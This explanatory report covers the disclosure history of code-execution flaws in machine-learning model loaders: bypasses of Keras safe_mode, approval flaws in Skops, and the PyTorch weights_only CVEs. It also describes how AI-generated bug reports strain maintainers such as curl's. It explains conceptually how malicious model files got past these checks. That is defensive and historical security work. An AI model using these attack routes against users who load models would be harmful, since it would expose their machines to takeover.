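A reporter may learn little from a "duplicate" verdict, as the Perceiver case also shows. ZDI asked for details of the fix five months after Hugging Face closed the report, and ZDI's timeline records no reply. None of the advisories gives Hugging Face's reasons, so it is unclear from them whether the company thought the flaws harmless, considered untrusted checkpoints the user's responsibility, or had other grounds. ZDI advised users only to "restrict interaction with the product", which is hard for anyone whose work depends on the library.

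### What a reporter can do after a refusal

If a vendor's security team refuses a report, the reporter can take it to the maintainers, who control the code and may disagree. In the Keras `safe_mode` case, the maintainers fixed what Google's team had declined to treat as a vulnerability. Contacting the maintainers is usually the best first step after a refusal, because it can produce a fix while the details are still private.

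The reporter can also go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can contact vendors and publish a note but cannot make anyone change code. A reporter who does this accepts that CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its site.

Reporters usually don't need anyone's agreement to publish. CERT/CC tells them that they own their information about a vulnerability and may disclose it at any time. However, a non-disclosure agreement can restrict them, and ZDI takes over the handling of flaws it buys from researchers. CERT/CC suggests giving users enough detail to understand and reduce the risk, but not a complete working attack. For a model loader, this could mean naming the affected function and versions and recommending a safer file format, without posting a malicious model.

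The reporter can also ask another CNA for a CVE identifier, though the CVE Program's rules determine which CNA may assign it. The security company JFrog points out in *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) that researchers can register a CVE without the maintainer's agreement. An identifier adds the flaw to the automatic scanners that many companies run, which can restart a stalled discussion but can also bring many complaints to volunteers who still think their code works as intended.

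### The load on maintainers

Some bad verdicts come from overwork. Huntr's *keras-team / keras*, the platform's public list of Keras reports, had 52 entries in a copy from 22 May 2026. Reporters had closed 16 of their own reports, including two titled "test" and six nearly identical ones from one account. Another 14 were duplicates and 13 were pending. Huntr had marked three as spam, two as informative and one as not applicable, and one had no clear status. Only two reports, on a way around `safe_mode` ($900) and a flaw in unpacking archives ($750), had received a reward and a CVE identifier.

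Seven of the 52 titles concerned Lambda layers. Five of these reports were duplicates, one was spam, and the reporter withdrew the other. People seem to keep rediscovering the same well-known behaviour, and each report still takes someone's time. The list covers only the entries visible on the page. Two reports received rewards, but the other 50 were not necessarily wrong, since a duplicate may describe a real flaw.

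The effect of AI on such reports is easiest to follow in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool and library. Curl does not load models, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on its security reports. After a long run of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist, the project announced in January 2026 that it would end its bug bounty, and did so on 1 February.

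The false reports then largely stopped, but the workload grew. According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), nearly every report after curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March showed signs of AI assistance, and about 15 to 16% proved to be vulnerabilities, a return to the earlier rate. By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quoted. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October that about ten new reports a day had arrived during one stretch that month.

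Most of these reports describe something real, but it is hard to decide whether it is a vulnerability, and Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at this. In November, for example, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single message. Curl had asked to join the service (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Stenberg wrote in an email on 14 November that the project had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs.

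This is a problem for model loaders. An AI tool can easily demonstrate that a pickle file executes a command, but that is rarely in dispute. The tool cannot determine whether the project promised to prevent this, so a maintainer has to read the policy and the report.

It is less clear how far curl's experience applies to other projects. In an email of 11 April, Stenberg wrote that more than twenty open-source projects had told him in an informal poll that they were also getting more reports of decent quality. But in GitHub's 2026 discussion of private reporting, a maintainer of a large project complained that average quality was falling as volume rose. GitHub described AI-generated reports that nobody had properly reviewed and reports that mistook real behaviour for a vulnerability, and checking even one poor report can take hours.

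Even better reports still need maintainers to act on them. Trail of Bits, a security company that uses AI to look for bugs in open-source projects, lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, and fixes for another 213 were waiting. Based on these figures, finding bugs now appears to be much quicker than dealing with them, although the remaining reports are not all neglected flaws, because maintainers closed some without a fix.

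### How projects changed their intake

Some organisations have raised the standard of proof or limited the number of reports they accept. In March 2026 Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its open-source reward programme and began to demand stronger evidence for some reports, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). GitHub now limits a reporter to five private reports a day to any one repository and 25 across all repositories. A repository accepts ten a day in total by default, though maintainers can change this limit and exempt people they trust. The reporting form also has an optional box for disclosing AI use. In July GitHub began requiring a track record for its own bounty programme, but researchers who do not yet meet the requirement can make up to four initial submissions (GitHub, 2026).

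Others have stopped paying bounties. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, paused new submissions because of the influx of AI-assisted research. TYPO3, a system for managing websites, ended its public bounty after the year's budget ran out, but still accepts reports and issues CVE identifiers. Huntr cited the burden on maintainers as a major reason for closing its open-source programme. Ending a bounty removes an incentive to send weak reports, but curl's experience suggests it does little to reduce the number of good ones.

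Curl went further on 26 October and began to handle reports of low and medium severity in public, keeping only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explained that over 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity, and that a public process lets more people help. The project received more than 50 public reports in the first few weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argued that the project could not ignore AI-written reports, because real flaws endanger users however they are found.

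The same rule would be harder to apply to a model loader. Reporters usually rate code execution as high or critical, but a maintainer who thinks of models as programs may see no vulnerability. The two sides would have to settle their main disagreement before they knew whether the report should be public.

Reporters can also reduce the load on maintainers. Anthropic aims to have people review the reports it sends, to suggest fixes where it can, and to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle. Stenberg asks for a short first paragraph in which a human explains the problem.

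A clear policy would help maintainers handle reports of real but intended behaviour. CNCF (2026), the foundation behind much cloud software, advised maintainers in September to include the project's threat model and its criteria for accepting a vulnerability in their reporting instructions. GitHub is exploring AI tools that would compare each report with the project's SECURITY.md and leave the decision to a person. Such a tool could quickly pick out reports about plain pickle loading, but it could also mislead a busy maintainer if the policy contradicts itself, as PyTorch's did over `weights_only`.

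## Keras safe_mode: refused by Google's security team, fixed by the maintainers

In 2025 Google's security team closed a report about Keras's `safe_mode` as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The Keras maintainers considered the same report and then fixed the code. People had already disagreed about Keras's responsibility to its users in 2024, when CERT/CC published a warning about Keras models although Google did not regard the behaviour as a vulnerability.

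### The 2024 warning

CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) describes a flaw in Keras versions before 2.13. When those versions loaded a model with a Lambda layer, which can hold arbitrary Python code, they rebuilt the code without checking it. An attacker could therefore add a malicious layer to a popular model and redistribute it.

CERT/CC notified Google on 10 January 2024 and published the note on 16 April, with the identifier CVE-2024-3660. Google held that there was no vulnerability and that TensorFlow's security policy, which warns that models are programs, covered the issue well enough. CERT/CC recorded this position and listed Google as "Not Affected", but published anyway because it wanted a CVE identifier to give users a clear reason to move to version 2.13 or later, where `safe_mode` is on by default.

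Under the heading "Explicit versus implicit security policy", CERT/CC explained why it considered a warning in a policy file insufficient. The explicit policy is the one developers write down, in this case TensorFlow's, while the implicit policy follows from what users assume. CERT/CC said newcomers to machine learning might assume that a trusted library runs only its own code when it loads a model, and that the loaded model only computes predictions. It acknowledged that the first assumption was wrong, but still asked developers to make their policies and code match both assumptions as far as possible.

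This standard is vague because nobody can test code against users' unwritten assumptions, and CERT/CC offered no evidence of how many users held them. Its advantage is that it covers people who never open a policy file, probably most of those who download models from a hub.

In the same note, CERT/CC pointed out that even the newer versions of Keras looked for Lambda layers only in `.keras` files, not in older formats such as HDF5 (`.h5`), a detail that became important in 2025. CERT/CC's main remedy, upgrading and leaving `safe_mode` on, therefore did not protect a user who opened a malicious `.h5` file. CERT/CC separately advised developers to load other people's models only in the newer format.

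### What the option was supposed to block

Keras 2.13 introduced `safe_mode` in 2023, before CERT/CC had contacted Google. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) incorrectly presents the option as Keras's response to CVE-2024-3660.

The documentation for `load_model`, the function that opens a saved model, described `safe_mode` only as a protection against "unsafe lambda deserialization" in "the Keras v3 model format". This means only that Keras would refuse to load Lambda layers from `.keras` files.

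The check in the code was just as narrow. A Lambda layer can either store its function in the file as Python bytecode or name a function already installed on the user's machine. JFrog explained that the loader raised an error only if it found the label that marks bytecode, so it accepted layers that named an existing function.

For about two years, nobody obtained a CVE identifier for a way around `safe_mode`, and Keras's advisory page on GitHub was empty. But Digregorio and colleagues found security fixes in the project's history that Keras had made without telling users. In January 2025, for example, Keras's creator, François Chollet, stopped the loader from accepting pickled data in a rarely used weights format. Somebody had reported this problem through Huntr in February 2024, apparently without success.

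### Two rounds of fixes in 2025

The first identifier, CVE-2025-1550, covered the attack described earlier, in which a model file names an ordinary Python function in place of a layer. The file contained no bytecode, so `safe_mode` did not stop it. Google, acting as the CVE Numbering Authority, rated the flaw 7.3 out of 10. Keras 3.9, released in early March 2025, added an allowlist that limited the loader to imports from Keras itself and a few companion packages.

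JFrog showed on 12 March, about a week after the release, that the fix was only partial. An attacker could no longer call functions outside Keras, but could still call Keras's own, including one that downloads a file and saves it in a folder of the caller's choice. A malicious model could use that function to overwrite files on the victim's machine, which in many cases leads to control of the machine. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* describes this as a bypass of the earlier mitigation and notes that it worked with the default settings.

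JFrog's post included working examples. The flaw's identifier, CVE-2025-8747, appeared five months later, on 11 August. OSV's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 as affected, so Keras put out three more releases (3.9.1, 3.9.2 and 3.10.0) with the flaw after it was public. JFrog and the researcher Peng Zhou had found it independently, and Google treated a report from Digregorio and colleagues as a third independent discovery.

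Their report also described a more serious flaw, which let a model file make the loader change Keras's internal record of whether safe mode was on. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-76* (2025), the file first called a Keras function that disables safe mode. A Lambda layer with embedded code could then load normally, even though the user's script still contained `safe_mode=True`. Google gave this flaw a separate identifier, CVE-2025-9906.

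Version 3.11.0 fixed this second problem. According to Corgea's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, the loader now applies the safe-mode rules before it reads anything the attacker controls. Digregorio and colleagues report that the loader also requires anything a file names to belong to a class that Keras is designed to save, and refuses a list of internal utilities that attackers could misuse.

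The restriction by class is stronger than the blocklist because it also excludes functions not yet known to be dangerous. Digregorio and colleagues warned that their demonstration used just one of several possible routes through Keras's internal functions, which is a good reason not to depend on a blocklist.

### The .h5 report

The third flaw that Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras was easy to exploit. An attacker could put malicious code in a Lambda layer and save the model in the older `.h5` format. The code ran even if the victim opened the file with `safe_mode=True`, because Keras ignored the option for `.h5` files and showed no error or warning.

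The researchers sent this report, like the others, to Google's Open Source Security Team. Google marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In the private discussion that followed, quoted in the paper, Google said that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and that it did not consider the option "reliable enough" for that. It advised: "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection."

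Google also told the researchers that its panel had changed its mind while handling their previous report. The refusal was therefore a judgment on `safe_mode` as a whole, and the `.h5` flaw was the first one reported after the panel changed its mind. Google had assigned an identifier to the first bypass only months before, so a researcher relying on that decision would have expected a different answer.

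Google's team added, "we don't speak for the Keras team—they might see it differently". It suggested requesting a code change on GitHub.

Gabriele Digregorio, the paper's first author, emailed the address in Keras's SECURITY.md and got no reply. HiddenLayer, which reported a different Keras flaw that July through the process in the same file, received an acknowledgement within two days. Digregorio then opened a private advisory on GitHub. He could have opened a public issue under Google's advice, but that would have alerted attackers to an unfixed flaw that anyone could exploit.

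The advisory is now public as OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025). In it, Digregorio quoted the documentation in full and conceded that the behaviour was "somehow intentional", since the option covered only `.keras` files. The complaint was that Keras gave no warning when the option had no effect, so users who turned it on would assume it was working.

Digregorio had asked several colleagues what they would expect to happen. All were security researchers who regularly reach the finals of the hacking competition at DEF CON, a large security conference. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. These few colleagues are a poor sample of Keras users, but they are unusually likely to read the sentence in the documentation correctly, so if they missed its meaning, it was probably not a sufficient warning for others.

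The Keras team accepted the concern and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3. Google, as the responsible CNA, then assigned CVE-2025-9905, although its security team had refused the report. In the record, published on 19 September 2025 (MITRE, *CVE-2025-9905*, 2025), Google says the "vulnerability" arose because Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` for `.h5` files.

### The loading path before and after the fix

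The omission is easy to find in Keras' *saving api*, an older copy of the source file that contains `load_model`. The function examines the model file and passes it, along with the user's settings, to one of two loaders. The call to the newer loader includes `safe_mode`, but the call to the `.h5` loader a few lines down omits it.

| Step | Versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 | Version 3.11.3 |
|---|---|---|
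| The user opens an `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True` | `load_model` accepts the setting | `load_model` accepts the setting |
| `load_model` recognises the older format | It calls the older loader without the setting | It calls the older loader with the setting |
| The older loader reaches a Lambda layer with embedded code | It rebuilds the function, and the code can run | It refuses the layer |
| The older loader reaches a Lambda layer that names an existing function | It has no safe-mode restriction to apply | It applies the same restrictions as for `.keras` files |

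Digregorio had proposed a simpler fix. Whenever a user opened an `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True`, Keras would stop with an error message saying that the option did not work for that format. The effect on existing programs could have been large, although the advisory called it minor. Since `safe_mode` is on by default, every program that loaded `.h5` files in the ordinary way would have failed until its owner turned it off. The maintainers' fix affects only models with the kinds of layer that Keras now blocks, so most old files should still open.

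The drawback of this choice is that Keras has to keep two loaders equally strict, which has already proved difficult. Version 3.13.2 blocked links from an HDF5 file to data elsewhere on the computer. Keras did not extend its checks on HDF5 files to the older `.h5` models until version 3.14.1, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.14.1*.

Some users may also wrongly conclude from Google's record that they are safe. It lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 as affected and all others as unaffected. But CERT/CC had described the same gap in 2024 for Keras 2.13 and later, so the 2.x versions that have `safe_mode` presumably ignore it for `.h5` files too. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 came out, Digregorio and colleagues counted 1.1 million downloads of version 2.15.0 and 900,000 of version 2.13.1. A scanner that relies on the record would not warn people who installed those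 versions.

Google also rated the flaw less severe than the GitHub advisory did, at 7.3 rather than 8.7. Google assumed that the attack is complex and requires some existing access to the victim's system. Neither assumption fits the report well, because the attacker only has to save a model in an old format and persuade someone to open it.

### Why the two teams could disagree

Google's word "infeasible" is a strange description of a flaw that the maintainers fixed largely by passing one more setting to an existing function. The word makes sense if Google meant making `safe_mode` reliable against every possible model file, which it had told the researchers it did not think possible in Python.

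Google's reward programme for open-source software refused the report. A reward panel has to decide which kinds of report count as vulnerabilities. If it accepts one `safe_mode` bypass, it will find it hard to refuse the next, and by mid-2025 it had reason to expect many more. It can reasonably conclude that `safe_mode` is a hardening measure and stop accepting reports of bypasses, even if a particular flaw would take only an afternoon to fix.

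A maintainer asks whether a change would improve the library enough to justify its drawbacks, and can decide that it would even while agreeing with Google that `safe_mode` will never be reliable. The Keras team fixed the `.h5` flaw without contradicting Google or promising to stop all malicious models. Someone who receives a "won't fix" from a vendor's security team therefore knows how the vendor classifies the flaw, but not whether the project would accept a patch.

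The arrangement still served users badly in one respect, because Google advised only a few researchers, in private, not to rely on `safe_mode`. The public learned of this advice from their paper. Until then, other users had only the option's name to judge it by. If Google's team thought the name was poor, asking the maintainers for a new name or a plainer warning would have been the most useful response, and it would have taken little more effort than the refusal.

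The outcome also depended on Digregorio trying a third route after a refusal and an unanswered email. Many reporters would have stopped after the first two attempts, or published the unfixed flaw, as the Zero Day Initiative does in such cases.

Keras's security policy, which the project added on 13 November 2023, gave neither team much guidance. It asked people to report flaws by email or through GitHub's private form and to allow 90 days for a fix. It described the maintainers as volunteers working "on a reasonable-effort basis", but did not mention `safe_mode` or say whether an untrusted model was in scope. In 2024 Google had relied on TensorFlow's policy instead, although Keras 3 can also run on PyTorch or the numerical library JAX without TensorFlow doing the computation. A sentence or two in Keras's own policy could have settled in advance whether a way around `safe_mode` counted as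 a vulnerability.

### More gaps in 2026

Google correctly predicted that `safe_mode` would continue to fail. The next flaw, CVE-2026-1462, involved a layer that wraps a TensorFlow SavedModel stored outside the `.keras` file. Keras loaded the external model from whatever location the file gave, even with `safe_mode` on. The attacker's code ran when the victim used the model to make a prediction, not during loading, so a victim who inspected the loaded model first might have noticed the problem in time.

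In January 2026, Keras released a fix that makes it refuse the layer when safe mode is on. The release notes, copied in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, list the change under "Security Fixes & Hardening" and include thanks to the people who reported flaws. Huntr assigned the identifier in April, and the flaw's Huntr listing shows that it paid a reward for the report. Google's bounty programme had declined the same general kind of flaw a few months earlier.

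Vulnerability databases describe the option in stronger terms than Google or Keras does. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) refers to "the security guarantees of safe_mode", and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1462* calls it a "security feature". Keras's documentation had made no such guarantee. These descriptions still influence what users expect, since many people will first learn of the option from a scanner alert.

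OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1487* concerns a layer that turns text into numbers using a vocabulary file. When Keras loaded this layer, a malicious model could make it read a private file from the victim's computer or fetch something from a network address, without running any code from the model. According to the record, `safe_mode` was meant to prevent such access, but the option's documentation had mentioned only Lambda layers and code execution.

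CVE-2026-12481 came from a small logic error: Keras treated safe mode as off when it was not set. The error affected some functions that rebuild a single layer or copy a model without going through `load_model`. If the program had not chosen a setting, these functions would rebuild a Lambda layer's bytecode without raising an error. The published record lists these functions but not `load_model`, so the flaw mainly threatened programs that process parts of other people's models, such as conversion tools.

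MITRE's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (2026), the record for this flaw, listed every version up to the latest as affected and no fixed version, so it was of limited use to anyone trying to fix the problem. Huntr published it on 3 July. Corgea, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, compared the source of several releases and found the mistake in versions 3.14.0 and 3.14.1. It found the correction in 3.15.0, where the protection stays on unless the program explicitly turns it off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026), an entry in the advisory database for Python packages, followed on 10 August.

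Corgea wrote that the flaw "breaks a boundary Keras users are explicitly told to trust". That overstates the case, because the documentation is modestly worded and Google refused to recognise a boundary. But the fix in 3.15.0 follows the usual practice for a boundary by refusing when in doubt.

A related flaw affected the layer that wraps a PyTorch module, which HiddenLayer had reported on in 2025. If the program had not set safe mode, Keras loaded the layer's data using PyTorch's unrestricted pickle loader. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12484* lists version 3.15.0 as vulnerable. OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) gives the same description but lists 3.15.0 as the fixed release, along with 3.12.3 for an older release line. Someone running 3.15.0 cannot tell from these entries whether they are protected, and would have to read the code or test it.

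These flaws support Google's view that people should not rely on `safe_mode`, but only partly support the reason it gave, that Python itself makes a safe mode impossible. The 2025 attacks that reused Keras's own functions fit that argument, since a flexible loader will always be able to call functions that an attacker can use. In most of the later flaws, though, the maintainers had a working check but had not applied it to an older format, to a particular layer or to a program that left the setting blank. More careful engineering can prevent such mistakes, for example by sending every loading route through one shared check, as Hugging Face did in Diffusers.

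### Skops: three reports, three fixes

Digregorio and colleagues also tested Skops, a library Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for saving scikit-learn models. Like Keras, it stores a model as a ZIP archive with a JSON description inside, but it leaves part of the security decision to the user, who must review and approve any type in the file that Skops does not already trust.

All three flaws let the loader do something the user had not approved. The researchers reported each in a private GitHub advisory, and the maintainers accepted all three.

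| Identifier | How the check and the loader differed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54413 | The user approved an object's type, but the file could also reach into the object's attributes, which Skops did not show | 0.12.0 verifies the real type and lists the attributes for approval |
| CVE-2025-54412 | The user saw a full name from the file, but the loader used only its last part and looked for that function in a different module | 0.12.0 accepts only the name of the module that the loader really uses |
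| CVE-2025-54886 | The tool that writes a model's description page opened files in other formats with ordinary pickle loading | 0.13.0 does this only if the user explicitly allows pickle |

The second flaw shows why user approval is a weak defence by itself. In the researchers' demonstration, the name shown to the user looked like part of a standard scikit-learn model. Even an expert would probably have approved it, because the name was harmless, but the loader did not use it.

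The maintainers worked with the researchers on the first two fixes and accepted the researchers' proposal for the third. GitHub assigned the identifiers, with severity ratings between 8.4 and 8.7. No separate vendor team had to decide whether the library's protection was a security boundary.

The Skops maintainers had an easier task than the Keras team in some respects, because they support one family of models and received three reports in a year, far fewer than the Keras team handles. Skops also had an earlier, similar flaw, CVE-2024-37065, in which an old setting made the library trust everything in a file. Parts of Skops used that setting internally, so users could be exposed without choosing it.

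The first two fixes were especially important because Hugging Face's scanners missed the attacks they block. Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their demonstration files to the hub with the company's permission. None of the scanners supported the Skops format, and the hub labelled the files for the first two flaws "Safe". Two scanners flagged the file for the third flaw, an ordinary pickle, as unsafe.

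To handle old formats, Skops now asks the user for permission before it opens a pickle, which keeps old files usable but leaves the decision to someone who may not understand the risk. Keras instead applied its newer checks to `.h5` files, so the user doesn't have to decide. Digregorio and colleagues generally recommend Skops's approach, with a clear warning, but they also credit the Keras team for protecting people who still depend on the older format. The Keras approach is probably safer for a user who has never heard of Lambda layers, provided that the maintainers keep both loaders up to date.

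## PyTorch weights_only: a protection promised, broken and then qualified

PyTorch came close to saying that `weights_only` made it safe to open a stranger's model, a claim Keras never made about `safe_mode`. A researcher who found a way around the option in 2025 relied almost entirely on PyTorch's statement. PyTorch accepted the report, fixed the flaw and issued an advisory. Six months after the advisory, it published limits to the protection, and three months after that it issued another advisory for a kind of failure those limits already mentioned.

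### How the restricted loader works

Since version 1.6, PyTorch has by default saved models as ZIP archives. One file in the archive, `data.pkl`, is a pickle that describes the saved objects, including the tensors. The tensors' numbers are in separate files beside it. Python's own pickle interpreter would let `data.pkl` import and call almost anything. With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch reads it with a stricter interpreter:

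1. When the file names a class or function, the loader looks for that name in a list of approved ones. It never imports anything at the file's request.
2. If the name is not on the list, loading stops with an error message that gives the name.
3. If the name is on the list, the loader builds the object or calls the function, using arguments from the file.

The loader cannot block all function calls, because restoring a tensor requires some. PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the source file for the interpreter, uses 34 of pickle's instructions, including those for importing and calling functions. The list of permitted functions limits what a file can call, but it cannot guarantee that the arguments make sense, a gap that became important in 2026.

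The original list of allowed types was short. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the 2022 code change that introduced the option, allowed numbers, strings, true/false values, lists, tuples, dictionaries and the empty value `None`. It also allowed PyTorch's own tensors, parameters, sizes and storages (the blocks of memory that hold tensors' numbers).

Users can add types to the list. One function approves a type until the program clears its approvals, and another approves it only within a chosen block of code. A third function lists the names in a file that still need approval. PyTorch warned in the documentation for version 2.6 that because this function inspects the file without loading it, it can miss types that appear only during loading, such as some of the number types in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays.

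As in Skops, the weakness of approval is that the user has to judge a name. If the user approves a powerful function, the file supplies the function's arguments, which can undo much of the protection.

### From option to default

For more than two years `weights_only` was off by default, so an ordinary call to `torch.load` still used unrestricted pickle. The 2022 change included an environment variable, a setting outside the program, that could force restricted loading everywhere. According to the change's description, the `weights_only` option addressed an older complaint about pickle "to some extent".

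In version 2.4, PyTorch began warning users about an upcoming new default. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the switch for development builds and version 2.6 in a November 2024 forum post, *BC-Breaking Change*. The post called unrestricted pickle "inherently unsafe" and cited a recent incident in which an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting malicious code in model checkpoints. The developer expected the new default only to "incrementally improve" safety. PyTorch's release post for version 2.6 was more emphatic, describing the change as an important security improvement that would break existing programs.

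How much broke depended on what people had saved.

| Contents of the file | Result under the new default | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| A state dict (a dictionary of weights) of plain tensors | Loads as before | Nothing needed |
| A whole model saved as a Python object | Loading fails | Turn the option off for a trusted file, and save only the weights in future |
| NumPy arrays, specialised tensors or other objects | Loading fails until the user approves their types | Approve each type named in the error message |

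According to the error message, the user can set `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can allow arbitrary code execution, or approve the type named in the message. Turning the option off takes one edit, while approving types may take several rounds, so a hurried user has a reason to choose the unsafe method. A second environment variable turns off the default for every call that does not set the option explicitly.

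PyTorch's guidance recommends `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints that contain whole models. PyTorch 2.6.0's security policy says that using this setting on an untrusted checkpoint "MUST never be done". Users can follow both only if they know where the checkpoint came from, and people who open an old one from a public hub often don't.

### CVE-2025-32434: a second way to load a file

Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song, security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, found that `torch.load` could load some files with code other than the restricted interpreter. Even with `weights_only=True`, the function accepted files in TorchScript, a format that lets a model run without Python. A TorchScript file contains the model's methods as well as its weights, so it holds a program by design. Zhou and Song (2025) presented the finding in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* at the DEF CON conference in August.

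The approved list applied to pickle instructions and had no effect on TorchScript programs. An attacker could choose which loader read a file by choosing the file's format. According to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a summary of Zhou and Song's talk at the Black Hat conference, TorchScript has more than 2,000 built-in operations. The pair found one that could write files and another that could read them. They ran code through two widely used programs, Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM, which serves language models. They also reported a heap overflow, in which a program goes past the end of a block of memory.

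Zhou's report, as published in the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), is only a few sentences long. Zhou links to PyTorch's security page, notes that PyTorch considered loading with the option on to be safe, and adds that everyone knows `weights_only=False` is unsafe, so people turn the option on to protect themselves. The report does not discuss security boundaries or PyTorch's general exclusion of untrusted models. Zhou had shown that the option did not remove the danger PyTorch recommended it for.

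GitHub, as the CVE Numbering Authority, assigned CVE-2025-32434 and published it on 18 April 2025. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The score is based on the assumption that the attack needs no user action, although a person or program has to load the file.

The record lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected, but releases from before 2022 did not have `weights_only`, the option with the flaw it describes. Those releases are not safer, since they can only load pickle without restrictions.

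### The fix and the versions that missed it

The fix makes the loader refuse files it cannot restrict. With `weights_only` on, `torch.load` no longer passes a file to the TorchScript loader. PyTorch also closed another old route, the tar archive format it used in its early years.

The advisory links only to the change for tar files. Alexander Lent examined that change in the Fedora Linux bug tracker entry for the flaw (Hanwate, 2025, *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*). Lent explained that PyTorch had no safe way to load the old tar files and had loaded them unsafely even when the user asked for restricted loading, but did not mention TorchScript. Anyone who copied only the linked change into an older version could therefore have left open the route that Zhou and Song described. Some people did want to add the fix to version 2.1.2 instead of upgrading.

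Version 2.6.0 was out by February 2025, so people who installed new releases promptly had the fix about two months before the advisory. But many projects pin PyTorch to an exact version so that an update cannot break their code. Conference Intel reports that such pins left users exposed long after the fix, though it gives no number of projects.

PyTorch probably made this problem worse by putting the fix and the new default in the same release. A project that stayed on version 2.5.1 because its old checkpoints would no longer load under the new default also went without the security fix. A separate release with only the fix would have let such projects patch the flaw and keep loading their checkpoints, but the advisory lists no fixed version before 2.6.0.

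vLLM had a related difficulty. Its maintainers had already responded to a report about malicious models by turning on `weights_only` wherever their program loaded a file. Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* reproduces their later advisory, which said that this "did not solve the problem" with older versions of PyTorch. A user could install the corrected vLLM, leave PyTorch alone and still be vulnerable.

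Linux distributions were also slow to fix the flaw. In December 2025, eight months after the advisory, Lent found that Fedora 42 was the only maintained Fedora release still affected, and proposed a fix on 25 December.

### The limits published in October 2025

The limits that PyTorch added to its documentation and security policy on 27 October 2025 concern denial of service and memory corruption. PyTorch words the two differently, which matters to anyone reporting a flaw.

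PyTorch states that the option "does not guard against" denial of service, such as a file that makes the program crash or run out of memory. A reporter who demonstrates a crash has therefore shown only what is already documented. PyTorch also writes that it tries to prevent memory corruption during loading, but that corruption "might still be possible". That admission still leaves PyTorch with a reason to fix the failures that people find.

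The documentation adds that a file can cause harm after loading. For example, it can supply positions and values that the user's program later uses to build a sparse tensor, which stores only its non-zero entries. If the positions are invalid, the program may read or write outside the tensor's memory, even though the restricted loader admitted only approved types.

Developers can plan around these limits, which makes them more useful than the earlier phrase "secure to our knowledge". For instance, a service that accepts uploaded models can load each one in a separate process with limited memory. But the documentation that PyTorch shipped with version 2.9.1 still lacked the limits, so users who read only the documentation for that version would have missed them.

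### CVE-2026-24747: corruption despite the warning

On 27 January 2026 PyTorch published an advisory for the sort of memory corruption that its documentation now mentioned. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) credits Zhou again and describes two causes, both in the restricted interpreter itself:

- The loader carried out an instruction for adding entries to a dictionary even when the object was not a dictionary.
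- The pickle could declare that a storage held a certain number of elements while the archive contained a different amount of data.

The size mismatch explains why an approved list is not enough. Tensors and storages have to be on the list because nearly every model uses them. If the loader accepts a false size, the resulting tensor extends past its real data into memory used for something else. Everything the file names is on the list, but a program that uses the tensor may overwrite its own memory, and an attacker can sometimes use that to take control of the program.

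The 2026 advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. The 2025 flaw scored slightly higher, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because they come from different versions of the scoring system and only the 2026 score takes into account that a user must open the file. The descriptions are better evidence of severity. Zhou and Song demonstrated code execution in 2025, whereas the 2026 advisory describes memory corruption that could "potentially" lead to it.

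Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, but some automatic scanners may not have warned users about it. People install PyTorch from Python's public package index as `torch`, the name used in the 2025 record. The 2026 record names a package called `pytorch` and lists only its versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2, so a scanner that relied on it would miss an ordinary installation. Debian, another Linux distribution, identified its own packages correctly. Its page for the NVD entry listed both 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable, so a Debian user could have the fix for the 2025 flaw and still lack the one for the 2026 flaw.

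### What a stated limit means for a report

PyTorch could have closed Zhou's second report by pointing to the documentation, but it published an advisory instead. This shows that a project can warn users that a protection may fail in a certain way and still treat each failure found as a vulnerability. Users then know not to depend on the protection completely and learn when to upgrade.

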